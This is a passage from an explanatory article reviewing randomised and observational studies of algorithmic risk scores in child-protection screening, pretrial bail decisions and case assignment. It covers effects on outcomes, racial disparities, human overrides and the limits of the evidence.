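The trial's evidence on race is weaker. Without the tool, workers were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate low-scoring Black children than other low-scoring children, and with it the gap nearly disappeared. But the trial included only 170 Black children, and some groups in this comparison had as few as 23 children. Access to the tool also appeared to reduce gaps in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income by half or more, but none of these reductions was statistically significant. Earlier drafts of the paper reported them as highly significant because of a programming error, which the latest version corrects.

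### Northampton County, where the highest scores mattered

A second trial produced the pattern one might have expected in Colorado. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, studied 4,752 child referrals over 14 months in Northampton County. Supervisors there decide which cases need closer scrutiny, and chance determined whether they received a risk score along with the usual records. Access to the score led to more services and foster-care placements for the children at highest predicted risk, and changed little for the others. It also reduced later reports of maltreatment. Baron and colleagues found no evidence that the score widened racial disparities in decisions or outcomes.

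The kind of decision may explain much of the difference. The Colorado teams had to decide whether a new allegation justified any investigation, which depended heavily on the allegation and the law. A score based on a family's past gives little information about either. A supervisor deciding how much attention a case needs has more reason to consider the family's history and more freedom to act on it.

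The trials also differed in who made the decisions. In Colorado, about five workers had to agree unanimously after a discussion, so one person who knew why a high score was misleading could persuade the rest. A supervisor reading a file may have nobody to explain this. Grimon and Mills believe group discussion contributed to their results, but they couldn't test this because teams made every decision in their trial. The two trials differ in so many ways that comparing them can't establish which difference mattered.

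The outcomes aren't directly comparable either. Later reports may fall because children are safer, but also because children in foster care are away from the homes that people had been reporting. In Colorado, repeat reports fell by only about 5% with access to the tool, which could easily be chance, even though hospital visits fell. Repeat reports from the police, who tend to be reliable, fell by 12.5%, while those from schools and other educators rose by 7.6%, and neither change was statistically significant. Allegheny County's first model predicted both repeat reports and removals. The county stopped predicting repeat reports because a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect, as its Department of Human Services explains in *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024).

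The rise in foster placements is harder to judge, because the score may have revealed children in serious danger or made supervisors too quick to separate families. The rise could also make a model look more accurate than it is. If a score predicts placement, as the one in Colorado does, and supervisors place more children because of high scores, more of its predictions come true. If an agency later retrained the model on those records, the model would learn to predict placements that its own scores had helped cause.

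### Racial disparities in Allegheny County

Allegheny County has used its tool much longer, since August 2016, but without a randomised trial. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) compared 79,725 reports, mostly of neglect, from before and after the tool was introduced. Over half of all reports in the county involve a Black child, so the study can provide more evidence about race than the Colorado trial can.

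Before the tool, staff were 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a report if it involved a Black child. The gap shrank afterwards:

| Gap between reports involving Black and White children | Reduction, in percentage points | Share of the earlier gap |
|---|---|---|
| Investigations, all reports | 3.3 | 31% |
| Investigations, reports with similar details and scores | 3.1 | 48% |
| Investigations, scores of 18 to 20 | 6.0 | 65% |
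| Removal from home within three months | 1.7 | 48% |

A before-and-after comparison can mistake some other change for the effect of the tool. To check for this in the result in the last row, Rittenhouse and colleagues looked at reports of abuse that state law requires the county to investigate, which the tool couldn't affect. If a general effort to treat families more equally had caused the improvement, the gap in removals should have narrowed for those reports too, but it hardly did. This estimate is less precise than the others and is significant only at the 10% level. The researchers couldn't run the same check on investigations, since the county investigates all of those reports.

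In Allegheny, the largest reduction was among children with the highest scores, whose cases are investigated by default unless a supervisor approves an exception. Staff in Colorado received only information, with no default. The default probably explains why the tool raised the rate of investigation for high-risk reports in Allegheny but not in Colorado.

It may also explain why only part of the change lasted. The overall gap in investigations dropped sharply in the year the tool was introduced and then grew again, but the reduction lasted among the highest scores.

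Rittenhouse and colleagues also looked for mistakes, because a smaller gap isn't necessarily good for children. They counted a case as missed if staff didn't investigate a family and the authorities removed a child within six months. Missed cases fell from 1.50% to 1.17% of reports involving White children and from 3.02% to 2.70% of those involving Black children. The share of reports that led to an investigation but no confirmed allegation fell by 18% for both groups.

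These figures suggest that the gap among high-risk children narrowed partly because staff investigated White families they would not have investigated before. That is progress if the goal is to find more children in danger, but it does less to address concerns about how often the agency investigates Black families. Removal is also an imperfect sign of a mistake, because it is the agency's own decision as well as the outcome the tool predicts.

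An earlier evaluation by outside researchers was less favourable. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (2019) reported that the tool and its accompanying policies may have slightly reduced one measure of accuracy. The county's summary, *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019), states that the evaluation's methods were less robust than those of a randomised trial.

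### Judges who overrode the score

American courts have used risk scores for longer than child-protection agencies have, but have achieved less with them. After an arrest, a judge decides whether to release the defendant before trial and whether to require bail. Many courts give the judge a score for the risk that the defendant will miss a hearing or commit another crime.

In 2011 Kentucky made judges consider a risk score and told them to release low- and moderate-risk defendants without bail money unless they gave a reason not to. Megan Stevenson found in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) that judges changed how they set bail, but the share of defendants who went free before trial rose only slightly. That increase faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed hearings and new crimes also increased a little.

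A trial in Kentucky that ended after the first few months would have missed the fading. The Colorado trial lasted 17 months and the Northampton trial lasted 14. In Colorado, the tool became available for every family when the trial ended, so nobody can compare the two groups there over a longer period.

Kentucky also shows that a default doesn't guarantee a lasting change. One possible reason is that Kentucky judges could override the recommendation alone, whereas Allegheny hotline staff need a supervisor to agree. Asking for approval takes effort and makes the exception visible. But judges are also more independent than hotline staff, and a court could hardly require them to get such approval.

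In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2023), Imai, Jiang and colleagues reported a Wisconsin trial that randomised whether a judge saw each defendant's risk assessment. Seeing it had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on what defendants did afterwards. As Grimon and Mills point out, the trial evaluated only one judge, so it can't show how others would respond. A less experienced judge might learn much more from the score than one who already weighs the same facts as the algorithm.

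Whether an override does harm depends on what the official knows. In Kentucky, Alex Albright found that judges were more likely to override a recommendation of release without bail money for Black defendants than for similar White defendants. In Allegheny, overrides protected families when the faulty data feed described earlier produced wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores, although nobody had told them about the fault. Colorado's tool gives scores but no recommendations. Workers there routinely acted against high scores, and children seem to have been better off.

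The override rate is therefore a poor measure of success. To find out whether staff are right to disagree with the tool, an agency has to follow the cases where they disagreed, as Grimon and Mills did for high-scoring children whom nobody investigated.

*Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) reports a trial that removed this discretion at Peru's environmental enforcement agency, where managers normally decide which analyst handles which case. When an algorithm assigned the cases instead, the share finished on time was 5 percentage points lower. Separately, the researchers gave randomly chosen cases a suggested completion date, which raised the share finished on time by about 4 points. However, assigning work is a different task from predicting risk, and another algorithm might have matched analysts to cases better.

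### Who runs the trials, and where

The people who built these tools took part in several of the evaluations. Rhema Vaithianathan led the development of the Colorado tool and helped develop the one in Allegheny, as Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019) shows. She and Emily Putnam-Hornstein, who lead a research programme on such tools, wrote the Allegheny study on race with a third researcher. Grimon and Mills did not develop the tools, but their trial belongs to the same programme, and the developers' centre supplied the scores and the records of which families had access.

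Results from a tool's own developers can still be correct. Developers know the data best, and few agencies would let outsiders run an experiment on child protection. The Colorado trial also has two safeguards that many evaluations lack. Its main outcome data come from hospitals, which had no stake in the tool, and the researchers registered the trial in the AEA RCT Registry (2022), a public register of economics experiments, before it began. They also disclosed and adjusted for a coding error by the developers that had affected how some families were assigned. But developers have a reason to choose the most favourable of several reasonable methods, so a trial by an independent team would be more convincing.

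The results are also imprecise, even though the trials were large for public services. Grimon and Mills would have needed about four times as many children, or nearly 19,000, to halve the uncertainty about injuries. A county of this size would take more than five years to refer that many.

Agencies that agree to a trial are probably not typical. The Colorado county had linked computer records, managers who encouraged staff to use the tool, and teams that already discussed every case. Its median household income was about 15% above the national median, and it investigated 30% of reports, compared with around half nationally. An agency with worse data or a single overworked screener might benefit less from the same score, or it might benefit more because its decisions have more room for improvement.

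Studies that cover many agencies avoid some of this selection, but their results conflict. Eiermann's *Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact* analyzes more than a million investigations in 121 American counties. After counties adopted risk scoring, investigators confirmed maltreatment less often for Black and Hispanic children and more often for high-risk children, which is consistent with scores directing attention to the children who need it.

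*Routinized Deference* (2025), which uses national data from 2010 to 2023, is much more pessimistic. It found that agencies that adopted screening algorithms did not investigate more cases, and that the share of investigations confirming maltreatment fell substantially. The paper attributes this to workers who are short of time accepting the algorithm's recommendation instead of analysing cases themselves. In Colorado, by contrast, workers did not defer to the score, and investigators found injuries more often when the team had seen it.

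Both studies could be right about different agencies. The national study compares places that chose to adopt an algorithm with places that didn't. An agency may adopt one because it is already losing experienced staff, and that loss could lower the confirmation rate by itself. But the Colorado teams had been trained not to rely on the score alone and knew that researchers were studying their decisions. Workers in an ordinary rollout may have neither the training nor the time to disagree with the score.
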